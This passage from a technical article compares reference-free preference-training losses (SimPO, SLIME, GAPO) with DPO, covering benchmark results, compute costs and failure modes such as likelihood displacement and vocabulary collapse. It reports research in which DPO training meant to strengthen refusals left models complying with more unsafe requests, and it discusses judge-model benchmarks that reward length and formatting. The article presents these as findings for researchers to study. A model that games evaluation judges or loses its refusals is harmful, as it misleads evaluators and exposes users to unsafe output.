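- `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward

For the worked pair with β = 2, the chosen response's reward starts at −1.8 and the rejected response's at −1.6, so the margin is −0.2 and the pair counts as wrong. If training moves the rewards to −1.2 and −2.2, the margin is 1.0 and the pair counts as right.

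The margin and the accuracy can both improve while the chosen answers become less likely. If the rewards for the same pair moved to −3.0 and −5.0, the margin would be 2.0 and the loss would fall to 0.31, but the typical token probability of the chosen answer would drop from 0.41 to 0.22. Plotting the chosen and rejected rewards separately is therefore important. Dividing them by β gives average log-likelihoods, which are comparable across runs with different reward scales.

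The 2024 version of TRL records metrics and saves checkpoints every 500 steps by default, so a run of 470 steps would finish before it reached the first of either. Recording metrics every 10 steps and saving four or five checkpoints solves the problem. TRL also leaves evaluation off by default, so the user has to supply held-out pairs and turn it on.

None of these metrics measures what the policy writes when it generates its own answers. Having the policy answer the same set of perhaps 100 prompts at every checkpoint reveals repetition, growing length and answers that never end. TRL can log such samples if the user sets `generate_during_eval`. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that training is "still too often driven by vibes" and describes plans for the library to warn users automatically when a policy is collapsing or drifting.

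### What a run costs

The savings of about 20 per cent in run time and 10 per cent in memory come from a single comparison on Llama-3-Base. The time saving was larger in a second comparison, in which Princeton NLP, the research group behind SimPO, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on the same pairs with each loss. On eight H100 processors, SimPO took about 100 minutes (*gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*) and DPO took about 150 (*gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card*), or about 13 processor-hours compared with 20.

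Running DPO's reference passes separately and storing the log-likelihoods lets DPO match SimPO's memory use. It can also save time during a hyperparameter search, because every run on the same pairs can reuse the stored values.

At the Gemma run times, trying all 48 SimPO hyperparameter combinations would take 640 processor-hours, compared with 240 for the 12 DPO combinations. SimPO takes less processor time than DPO only if the trainer limits the search to a similar number of runs.

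### The 2024 results on chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues' main results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old. The table gives win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. The last column shows how much longer SimPO's answers were than DPO's on Arena-Hard.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | SimPO | Extra length |
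|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 11% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4% |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 25% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | −5% |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, seven of them by well more than the reported uncertainty. In the eighth, Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, the lead was 1.2 points and the confidence intervals overlapped. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO also beat the best of the eight other methods tested by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every setting.

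CPO beat SimPO in one setting, scoring 22.6 per cent on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct compared with SimPO's 21.0, though the intervals overlap again. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's answers were about 50 per cent longer and that Arena-Hard has no length penalty. The same objection applies to SimPO's largest lead over DPO, 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base, where SimPO's answers were 25 per cent longer. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO lengthens answers on Arena-Hard by only about 5 per cent, but their detailed figures support this only for Mistral-Instruct. Length alone can't explain the scores, because CPO wrote even longer answers than SimPO on Llama-3-Base and scored far lower.

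Some scores for weaker methods are unreliable because the paper's main table and detailed appendix give the same Llama-3-Base results for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO but assign them to the three methods differently. The SimPO and DPO scores agree, apart from a rounding difference.

Better labels reduced SimPO's advantage. The next table compares the two losses on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The raw win rate is not corrected for length, and the last column gives the average answer length that AlpacaEval 2 reports.

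| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 2,000 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 1,777 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 58.9 | 2,016 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 72.4 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 1,833 |

The judge preferred answers from the two losses almost equally often. SimPO still leads on AlpacaEval 2 because the benchmark corrects for length and SimPO's answers were about 10 per cent shorter. Giving equally convincing answers in fewer words is an improvement, but a smaller one than a 5-point lead in quality would be. Meng and colleagues themselves conclude that a strong starting model and better data reduce the differences between losses. This fits the small differences that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found when they tuned the losses equally.

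### What model judges miss

Judge-based benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but judge models give higher scores for some features that have little to do with quality. Length is the best known, and a large gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates suggests that length is influencing the judge. CPO on Mistral-Instruct, for example, scores 28.8 per cent raw and 23.8 per cent length-controlled. SimPO's length-controlled score is higher than its raw score in three of the four main settings tested by Meng and colleagues, who call the pattern consistent and cite it as evidence that SimPO doesn't exploit length. The exception is Mistral-Instruct, where SimPO scores 34.8 per cent raw and 32.1 per cent length-controlled, and its answers are 21 per cent longer than DPO's.

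The correction doesn't cover formatting. One AlpacaEval prompt asks what language people speak in Argentina. The Llama-3-Base model trained with SimPO answers in one sentence that the official language is Spanish, specifically the Argentine variety. The Llama-3-Instruct model trained with SimPO adds a numbered list on grammar, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues present the second answer as better because it is detailed and well formatted. However, the item on pronunciation is partly wrong. It says that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" with a "sh" sound, but they use that sound for "ll" and "y". A judge that gives credit for detail and layout can easily score such an answer above a short, entirely correct one.

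In the Base settings, related models also supplied the training labels and judged the results: GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback answers, and GPT-4 Turbo did the judging. If both score certain phrasing or structure highly, training on GPT-4's scores will raise the trained model's win rate under GPT-4 Turbo even where a human reader sees no improvement. This affects every loss trained on the data, but it would inflate the win rate more for a loss that fits the labels more closely.

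Meng and colleagues used only automated metrics during development. Their one check with people came afterwards, when they submitted their Gemma model to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It rose from 36th place to 25th, which made it the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters as of 16 September 2024, so users saw an improvement too. But on AlpacaEval this 9-billion-parameter model had scored 72.4 per cent, far above GPT-4 Turbo at 55.0 and Claude 3 Opus at 40.5. A model that users ranked 25th is unlikely to be that much better than the strongest commercial models of the time. AlpacaEval is therefore more useful for detecting progress between versions of one model than for comparing different models.

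The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench, a third benchmark in the paper. GPT-4 Turbo grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. On Llama-3-Instruct, both DPO and SimPO average 7.0, compared with 6.9 for the starting model. Meng and colleagues attribute the small differences between methods to chance and the limited number of questions.

Sampling settings can favour one method over another. For AlpacaEval on Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures with the DPO model and used the best one for every method. If anything, this favours DPO, which makes SimPO's lead there more credible.

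### Effects on mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness

Tests with fixed answers show costs that the chat benchmarks miss. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K in the four original settings.

| Setting | Start | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

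SimPO lowered the mathematics score in every setting. Its largest drop was 18 points, on Llama-3-Instruct. DPO, which uses a reference model, had about the same drop there, so removing the reference model can't be the only cause. On Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base, however, SimPO lost about 5 to 7 points more than DPO. ORPO, which has a supervised term, kept most of the original ability and raised the scores of both Base models. The next section examines why mathematics scores fall.

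TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, rose with SimPO, from 51.7 to 60.7 on Llama-3-Instruct, from 45.3 to 59.5 on Llama-3-Base and from 40.4 to 50.7 on Mistral-Base, but by less than 2 points on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data emphasises truthfulness, which was one of the four qualities that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback. They list the lack of any explicit provision for safety or honesty among SimPO's limitations, and they don't treat the higher scores as proof that it makes models honest.

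An average over such tests can hide a serious drop on one of them. Llama-3-Instruct's average over the six tests that Meng and colleagues used fell only from 66.9 to 65.3 after SimPO, because a large gain on TruthfulQA and a small one on ARC (school science questions) offset more than half of the drop in mathematics.

A model's score also depends on how the test obtains its answers. After the release of the Llama 3 model trained on ArmoRM labels, users complained of worse results in mathematics and general knowledge. The model had scored 66.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 67.1 for the starting model. That version of the test included five worked examples in the prompt. When Meng and colleagues used ZeroEval, which gives no examples, the trained model scored 54.9, compared with 61.7 for the starting model. Testing without examples is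 closer to the normal use of a chat model.

They also retrained the model at lower learning rates. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (ZeroEval) | MMLU (ZeroEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

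Halving the learning rate kept two-thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and avoided more than nine-tenths of the loss on GSM8K. Choosing between these runs by chat score alone would select the one with the largest loss on GSM8K. It is better to set a limit in advance, such as a loss of no more than 2 points in mathematics and knowledge, and then choose the run with the best chat score among those within the limit.

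Gemma 2 behaved differently. At learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, its AlpacaEval score stayed between 71.0 and 72.4, its GSM8K score never fell below the original 87.4, and its MMLU score dropped by at most 1.2 points. Meng and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another, so each new starting model needs its own tests.

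Adding a supervised term to SimPO is another way to preserve mathematical ability, but it can weaken chat performance. On Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger labels, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7 to 64.1 per cent but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's advice that combining CPO and SimPO gives "more stable training and improved performance". The combination may help on some tasks, but the term is on by default in TRL and ms-swift, and users who leave it on could lose much of SimPO's benefit in chat.

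### Who uses these losses

Reference-free losses are widely available, but DPO has more stable support in the main libraries. In March 2026, Hugging Face divided TRL into a stable part, which includes DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and an experimental part. *TRL*, Hugging Face's June 2026 overview of the library, lists the ORPO trainer and the CPO trainer, which contains SimPO, as experimental. Experimental code can change without notice, so a project that depends on SimPO should pin its TRL version.

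This classification provides some evidence about demand. TRL has about 3 million downloads a month, and Hugging Face says it promotes a method when enough people use it to justify maintaining it. The next candidates for promotion are KTO, a loss that uses a reference model but doesn't need preference pairs, and several methods for training one model on another's outputs. None of them is a reference-free preference loss. The experimental label doesn't measure quality, though, since PPO has it too.

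Hugging Face's comparison of nine training libraries lists SimPO for only two, TRL and OAT. That count is probably too low, because the comparison lists only DPO for torchtune, although PyTorch documents a SimPO loss for it. ModelScope also supports SimPO, and its *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* shows how to use the method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct reply in Chinese.

Hugging Face describes a shift from preference losses towards reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, particularly for mathematics, code and tool use. A program can test whether answers to these tasks are correct, so there is less need to infer quality from preference pairs. SimPO and DPO remain most useful for tasks without such a check, such as open-ended conversation, where evaluation also depends most on model judges.

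## How preference training without a reference goes wrong

A SimPO run can lower its loss and rank more held-out pairs correctly while the model's answers get worse. The loss depends only on the gap between two average log-likelihoods, and the gap can widen without either likelihood rising. DPO has the same weakness, so several of these failures also occur with a reference model. Researchers have demonstrated some of them only with a reference model.

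### Likelihood displacement

The table shows two ways training could produce a gap of 1 nat per token on the worked pair, with β = 2 and γ = 1.

| | Chosen average | Rejected average | Gap | Loss | Typical token probability, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.46 | 0.41 |
| Chosen answer gains | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Both answers lose | −1.9 | −2.9 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

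If both answers become less likely, the log-likelihood of the 20-token chosen answer falls from −18 to −38, making it about 500 million times less probable. The training loss is the same as if the chosen answer had become more likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the mean log-likelihood of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

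Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, large datasets or long answers. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

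| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", "maybe", "no" and "never" |

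The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing, so the size of a fall doesn't show how harmful it is. The harmful cases came from pairs of responses with similar meanings. For example, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it answer "Yes".

### Where the lost probability goes

At each position, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Every token has an output vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on one pair of tokens moves the hidden state in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The logit of any other token rises in proportion to how well its output vector lines up with that direction.

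An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can favour the wrong word. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The direction W⁺ − W⁻ is (−1, −1). One full step in that direction changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end with 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. "No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained all of the probability that the other two lost. (Training also adjusts the output vectors, which helps "No" directly and which the example leaves out.)

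The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as better. The models already refused often, so for over 70 per cent of prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, the share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Training had lowered the probability of both refusals in a pair, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

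To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

If S⁺ = (2, 1), a rejected answer at (3, 1) has a CHES score of 7 − 5 = 2, and one at (1, −2) has a score of 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The chosen answers' log-likelihood fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets.

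In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores reversed the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Computing the scores takes only one pass over the data, but discarding at least 85 per cent of the pairs is a serious drawback. Razin and colleagues did not test this filtering in ordinary chat training, so it is unclear whether it would help there.

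All of these experiments used DPO, and Razin and colleagues repeated some of them with IPO. They extended the theory, but not the experiments, to SimPO. SimPO does displace likelihood. Meng and colleagues saw chosen answers become less likely as γ increased, and Çağatan and Akgün saw log-likelihoods fall to extreme values at a high learning rate. Neither group tested whether SimPO can also make a model refuse less often. The length-normalised CHES score should suit SimPO, because SimPO's gradient also averages over tokens.

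Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe another route, the squeezing effect. Pushing down rejected tokens moves probability towards tokens that the original model already favoured, as Li, Javanmardi and colleagues summarise it in *ECHO* (2026). Because a softmax converts logits into probabilities, gradient descent on a rejected token lowers its logit and raises each other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and the last one is rejected. One large step changes these to 0.79, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.002. The rejected token had only 0.01 to lose, but the most likely token gained 0.09, mostly from the second token. If the second token starts a better answer, that answer has become less likely.

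When both answers share the preceding text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect. Squeezing therefore arises in text found only in the rejected answer, and shared parameters spread it to other text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies DPO in models that also process images, traces the effect to easy rejected answers, which already have low probability under the model. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected answer remains too large. SimPO's gradient has the same form, so it should be susceptible to squeezing too.

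### Pairs that differ in one token

Arithmetic produces preference pairs that are almost identical. Suppose the chosen answer is "12 − 5 = 7, so seven apples are left" and the rejected answer has an 8 in place of the 7 but the same words after it. The text before the digit is the same in both answers, so the increase in its probability from the chosen answer cancels the decrease from the rejected one. At the digit, training makes 7 more likely and 8 less likely, as intended.

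When the chosen and rejected answers differ in only one digit, the harm comes from the tokens after it. Training pushes a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.7 after the wrong one. Training then pushes the word up by 0.1 in the chosen answer and down by 0.3 in the rejected one. Because the two contexts are nearly the same, both pushes act on almost the same hidden state, and the net effect of −0.2 makes "seven" less likely in both. This happens at every later word that fits the correct digit better, so a long solution can lose more likelihood on its shared text than it gains on the digit. SimPO does not prevent this, because the answers have the same length and length normalisation scales both equally.

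However, similar wording is generally a poor predictor of displacement. Earlier work had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, as a warning sign. Razin and colleagues also ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this measure, but it failed to identify the harmful pairs, and in most of the sets the chosen answers became more likely. Chat data contains few near-copies, so this test is weak evidence about arithmetic, where the case that similar wording causes displacement rests mainly on the argument above. Displacement of shared reasoning steps is a plausible cause of SimPO's lower GSM8K scores, but none of these experiments measured both displacement and GSM8K scores.

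### The offset that collapses the vocabulary

*ECHO* describes a more severe failure, in which a model ranks answers almost perfectly but mostly repeats one token when it generates text. Li and colleagues first saw it in a model for driving decisions. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers, ranked by how dangerous the outcome would be. Their loss scores answers by average log-likelihood and has no reference model. With two answers instead of four, it would be SimPO without the margin. They set β between 0.12 and 0.40 depending on the driving scene, far below SimPO's usual 2 or more. After 504 steps, the model put the best answer first in 99.5 per cent of unseen lists. When it generated text, however, 96 per cent of its samples degenerated, almost all into repetition of the fragment "textt", to which the original model had given almost no probability.

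The cause was a shift in the hidden states. To measure it, Li and colleagues ran the same rejected answers through the original and trained models, subtracted the original hidden state from the trained one at every position, and averaged the differences to get what they call the common-mode offset. This offset points in nearly the same direction for all prompts and for both chosen and rejected answers.

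A shift that affects both answers equally barely changes the gap between them, so the loss does little to prevent it. In four collapsed runs, adding the trained offset to the original model lowered the log-likelihoods of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

Four tests support the claim that the offset causes the collapse:

- Adding only the offset to the original hidden states made the collapse token the most likely one at nearly every position. Adding only the remaining, position-specific changes rarely did.
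- When Li and colleagues removed the offset from the rejected answers' hidden states before computing the loss, training on the driving lists no longer produced the collapse.
- Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model caused collapse on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not.
- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model cut its degenerate answers from 100 to 0 per cent on 60 prompts.

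The offset becomes dangerous when it lifts one token above the token that the original model would have chosen. Li and colleagues express this as a dose:

dose = g / m

Here m is the original model's logit for its top token minus its logit for the candidate token, and g is the advantage the offset gives the candidate. In the UltraFeedback runs on Llama-2, the median m was 17.5 nats, so the top token was initially about 40 million times as probable as the candidate. At that margin, an offset with g = 9 has a dose of 0.5 and leaves the order unchanged, while g = 20 gives a dose of 1.1 and puts the candidate on top. In 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below one. However, a dose above one isn't enough to cause a takeover, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still wrote fairly fluent text.

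With their own loss, Li and colleagues saw collapse in 14 of 17 base models, some only after six times the normal amount of training. They tested SimPO separately on UltraFeedback. The normal budget was three passes over about 15,700 pairs, which is as many examples as the original SimPO recipe uses in three-quarters of an epoch. Some runs trained all of the model's parameters, and others trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. A degenerate sample is repetitive or nearly empty. The win rate is the share of 300 held-out prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

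| Run | Budget | Dose | Degenerate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, Llama-2 base, adapter | 1× | 0.29 | 0.7 | 7 |
| | 3× | 0.53 | 28 | 6 |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base, all parameters | 1× | 0.33 | 0.7 | 10 |
| | 3× | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
| SimPO, Llama-3.1 base, all parameters | 1× | 0.52 | 30 | 13 |
| | 3× | 1.30 | 86 | 3 |
| SimPO, Llama-3 after supervised training, all parameters | 1× | 0.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
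| | 3× | 0.19 | 0 | 34 |
| DPO, Llama-2 base, adapter | 1× | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
| | 3× | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |

The rise from 0.7 to 80 per cent started from a run that had already failed. Its win rate was 10 per cent because it wrote strings of unrelated words, which Li and colleagues call diffuse degradation and which a test for repetition doesn't detect. Adding the SimPO offset alone to the original model did not reproduce this degradation, so the offset explains the later collapse but not the earlier loss of quality.

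These runs also skipped the supervised stage that SimPO normally follows. The fairest test of the published method is the run that started from Meng and colleagues' own supervised Llama 3 model and used their settings. It improved on its starting model with the normal amount of training and never collapsed. With three times as much training, it ranked more held-out pairs correctly (75 per cent, up from 67), but its win rate fell from 63 to 34 per cent. The practical danger for an ordinary SimPO run is therefore a gradual loss of quality from too much training. The tripled training was about two and a quarter epochs of the original data, less than TRL's default of three.

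Li and colleagues explain the difference between losses by their demand, the gap per token at which a loss almost stops widening it. They define this as the point where β times the gap, minus γ, reaches 5, so SimPO's demand is (5 + γ)/β. That is 2.4 nats for β = 2.5 and γ = 1. Their own loss has a demand of about 42 nats with β = 0.12, its setting on UltraFeedback. DPO with β = 0.1 has a demand of only 0.3 nats because it sums over the whole answer. By the same formula, TRL's default values for SimPO (β = 0.1, γ = 0.5) give a demand of 55 nats, more than the loss that collapsed had. Li and colleagues did not test those defaults, which also include a supervised term.

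Adding a reference model to their own loss made no difference, and 99 per cent of samples still degenerated, so a missing reference is not the cause of this collapse. But low demand isn't enough to prevent degradation. With β = 10, their loss has a demand of 0.5 nats, close to DPO's, and the model's answers still degraded in the diffuse way. Outside their two main settings, each result comes from a single random seed.

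Li and colleagues' repair subtracts the offset from the hidden states of the rejected answers when computing the loss. It can also penalise the offset's size and the largest boost it gives any token. On the driving lists, where the repaired runs also included a supervised term, none of four base models collapsed at up to three times the normal budget. At six times the budget, two OLMo models failed in other ways, and an additional penalty fixed only one of them. Li and colleagues tested the repair on their own loss but not on SimPO.

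### A supervised term on the chosen answers

Adding a supervised term is the simplest way to make the loss depend on more than the gap. If we subtract λ times the chosen answer's average log-likelihood from the SimPO loss, with λ = 1, the loss is 0.71 for the outcome in the first table where the chosen answer gains likelihood and 2.21 for the outcome where both answers lose it. The supervised term's gradient with respect to that average log-likelihood is also constant, whereas SimPO's gradient shrinks as the gap widens.

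The supervised term prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, although filtering by CHES raised refusal rates further. It was also the most effective part of the repair that Li and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback. Their loss had a win rate of 64 per cent with a supervised term of weight 1, 65 per cent with the offset controls added, and 17 to 20 per cent with offset control but no supervised term.

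The supervised term protects only text that appears in chosen answers. On the driving lists, at three times the normal budget, it kept degenerate samples to 2 per cent, but one rare token still received 71 per cent of the probability that training had moved. In such runs, the collapse can shift to positions after the end of the answer, where the term has no effect. Ordinary samples end before those positions, so they don't show the problem.

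The supervised term can also lower chat quality. When Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the mathematics score rose but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 12 points. This may be because lowering the likelihood of rejected answers is useful in itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into the part that raises the likelihood of chosen answers and the part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones, and suggests that the second part may help DPO generalise better than supervised training does. A strong supervised term makes preference training more like supervised training, so it is sensible to start with a small weight, such as 0.1, and increase it only if the chosen answers keep losing likelihood.

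### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a small supervised term with a limit on how far rejected tokens can fall. Their loss is the sum of three parts, where Δ = a⁺ − a⁻ is the gap in average log-likelihood:

- 0.1 × (−a⁺)
- 0.1 × the average of softplus(−log p_t − 1.25)^2.5 over the rejected answer's tokens
- max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5 (Δ − 1))

The first part is the supervised term. In the second part, p_t is a token's probability and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of max(0, z). This penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly for unlikely ones. It is 0.02 at a log-probability of −0.8, which is the average for the rejected answer in the worked pair, and 2.8 at −5. The third part replaces SimPO's logistic curve and is exactly zero once the gap reaches 1.5 nats.

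If all tokens in the rejected answer are equally likely, SLIME's loss for the cases in the first table is 0.34 when the chosen answer becomes more likely and 0.89 when both answers become less likely. Most of the difference comes from the penalty on unlikely rejected tokens.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for a supervised stage and the rest for preference training. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, then the Arena-Hard win rate (%).

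| Model | After supervised stage | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME has the best MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, it scores slightly below DPO on Llama and slightly above it on the other two, but every difference is within the reported uncertainty.

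The large lead over SimPO is less informative. Afanasyev and Iov report a γ of 0.2 for SimPO on every model but don't state β. If they left β at TRL's default of 0.1, SimPO ran with a poorly suited setting. They attribute its low scores to "unlearning" of good answers, which is a reasonable guess, but they infer this from benchmark results and report no likelihoods.

In SLIME's ablations on Gemma, removing the supervised term lowers the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowers it to 5.74, but changing that penalty's exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowers it even more, to 5.66, so much of the drop to 5.74 could be chance. SLIME also has seven constants to tune, and the paper reports no tests on larger models.

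### GAPO

Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization, or GAPO, addresses a different problem. SimPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and some of those pairs have the wrong label. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, therefore base the weight on how easily a pair's gap shrinks. For each batch, they make a small temporary change to the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the batch's average gap fastest. If Δ is a pair's gap under the current model and Δ′ its gap under the changed one, the loss is

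−log σ( β (Δ − Δ′) − γ )

Training treats Δ′ as a constant. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient weight is 1.38 for a pair whose gap falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and 0.54 for a pair whose gap falls from 1.0 to 0. SimPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.54 because both have a current gap of 1.0.

The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
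| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 74.0 |

Cho and colleagues repeated the Mistral comparison with three further seeds, and GAPO scored higher than SimPO each time, averaging 34.5 per cent against 31.4. GAPO also kept more mathematical ability than SimPO. With Mistral-Instruct, it scored 40.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 36.6 for SimPO and 41.8 for DPO. A GAPO training step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step, but the extra computing time doesn't explain the gain, because two epochs of SimPO reached only 33.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

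When the labels of 20 per cent of the pairs were swapped to test the effect of wrong labels, GAPO scored 27.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO scored 25.1 per cent. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30 per cent had swapped labels, compared with 20 per cent overall. A low weight is therefore only a weak sign of a wrong label, and most of the pairs to which GAPO gives low weights are labelled correctly.

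GAPO does not fix likelihood displacement. It reweights the pairs, but the gradient for each pair still acts only on the gap, so both answers can lose likelihood, as with SimPO. It also removes a safeguard, because SimPO weakens its updates as the gap widens. GAPO's weight depends only on how sensitive the gap is, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin can keep a high weight. The main experiments include no measurements of chosen likelihood that would show whether this causes problems in longer runs.

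The sensitivity measure may be more useful for selecting data. Cho and colleagues ranked pairs by sensitivity, then ran ordinary SimPO on the least sensitive 30 per cent. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.06, compared with 0.18 when training on a random 30 per cent. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was slightly higher than with the random subset, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 13.8 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent.

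### Warning signs to log

Ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of these failures. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs on Llama-2, Li and colleagues found that models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers (the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78). The margin at which collapse began differed several-fold between models, so there is no single safe upper limit across models.

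Measuring repetition is easy but misses diffuse degradation. In the SimPO run from a supervised Llama 3 model, no samples were degenerate at three times the normal budget, but the starting model's average log-likelihood for the samples had fallen from −1.35 to −3.86. This means the probability of a typical token had fallen from 0.26 to 0.02. Scoring the policy's own answers with the starting model, as recommended earlier, reveals this drift, and the same scores go into the KL divergence estimate.

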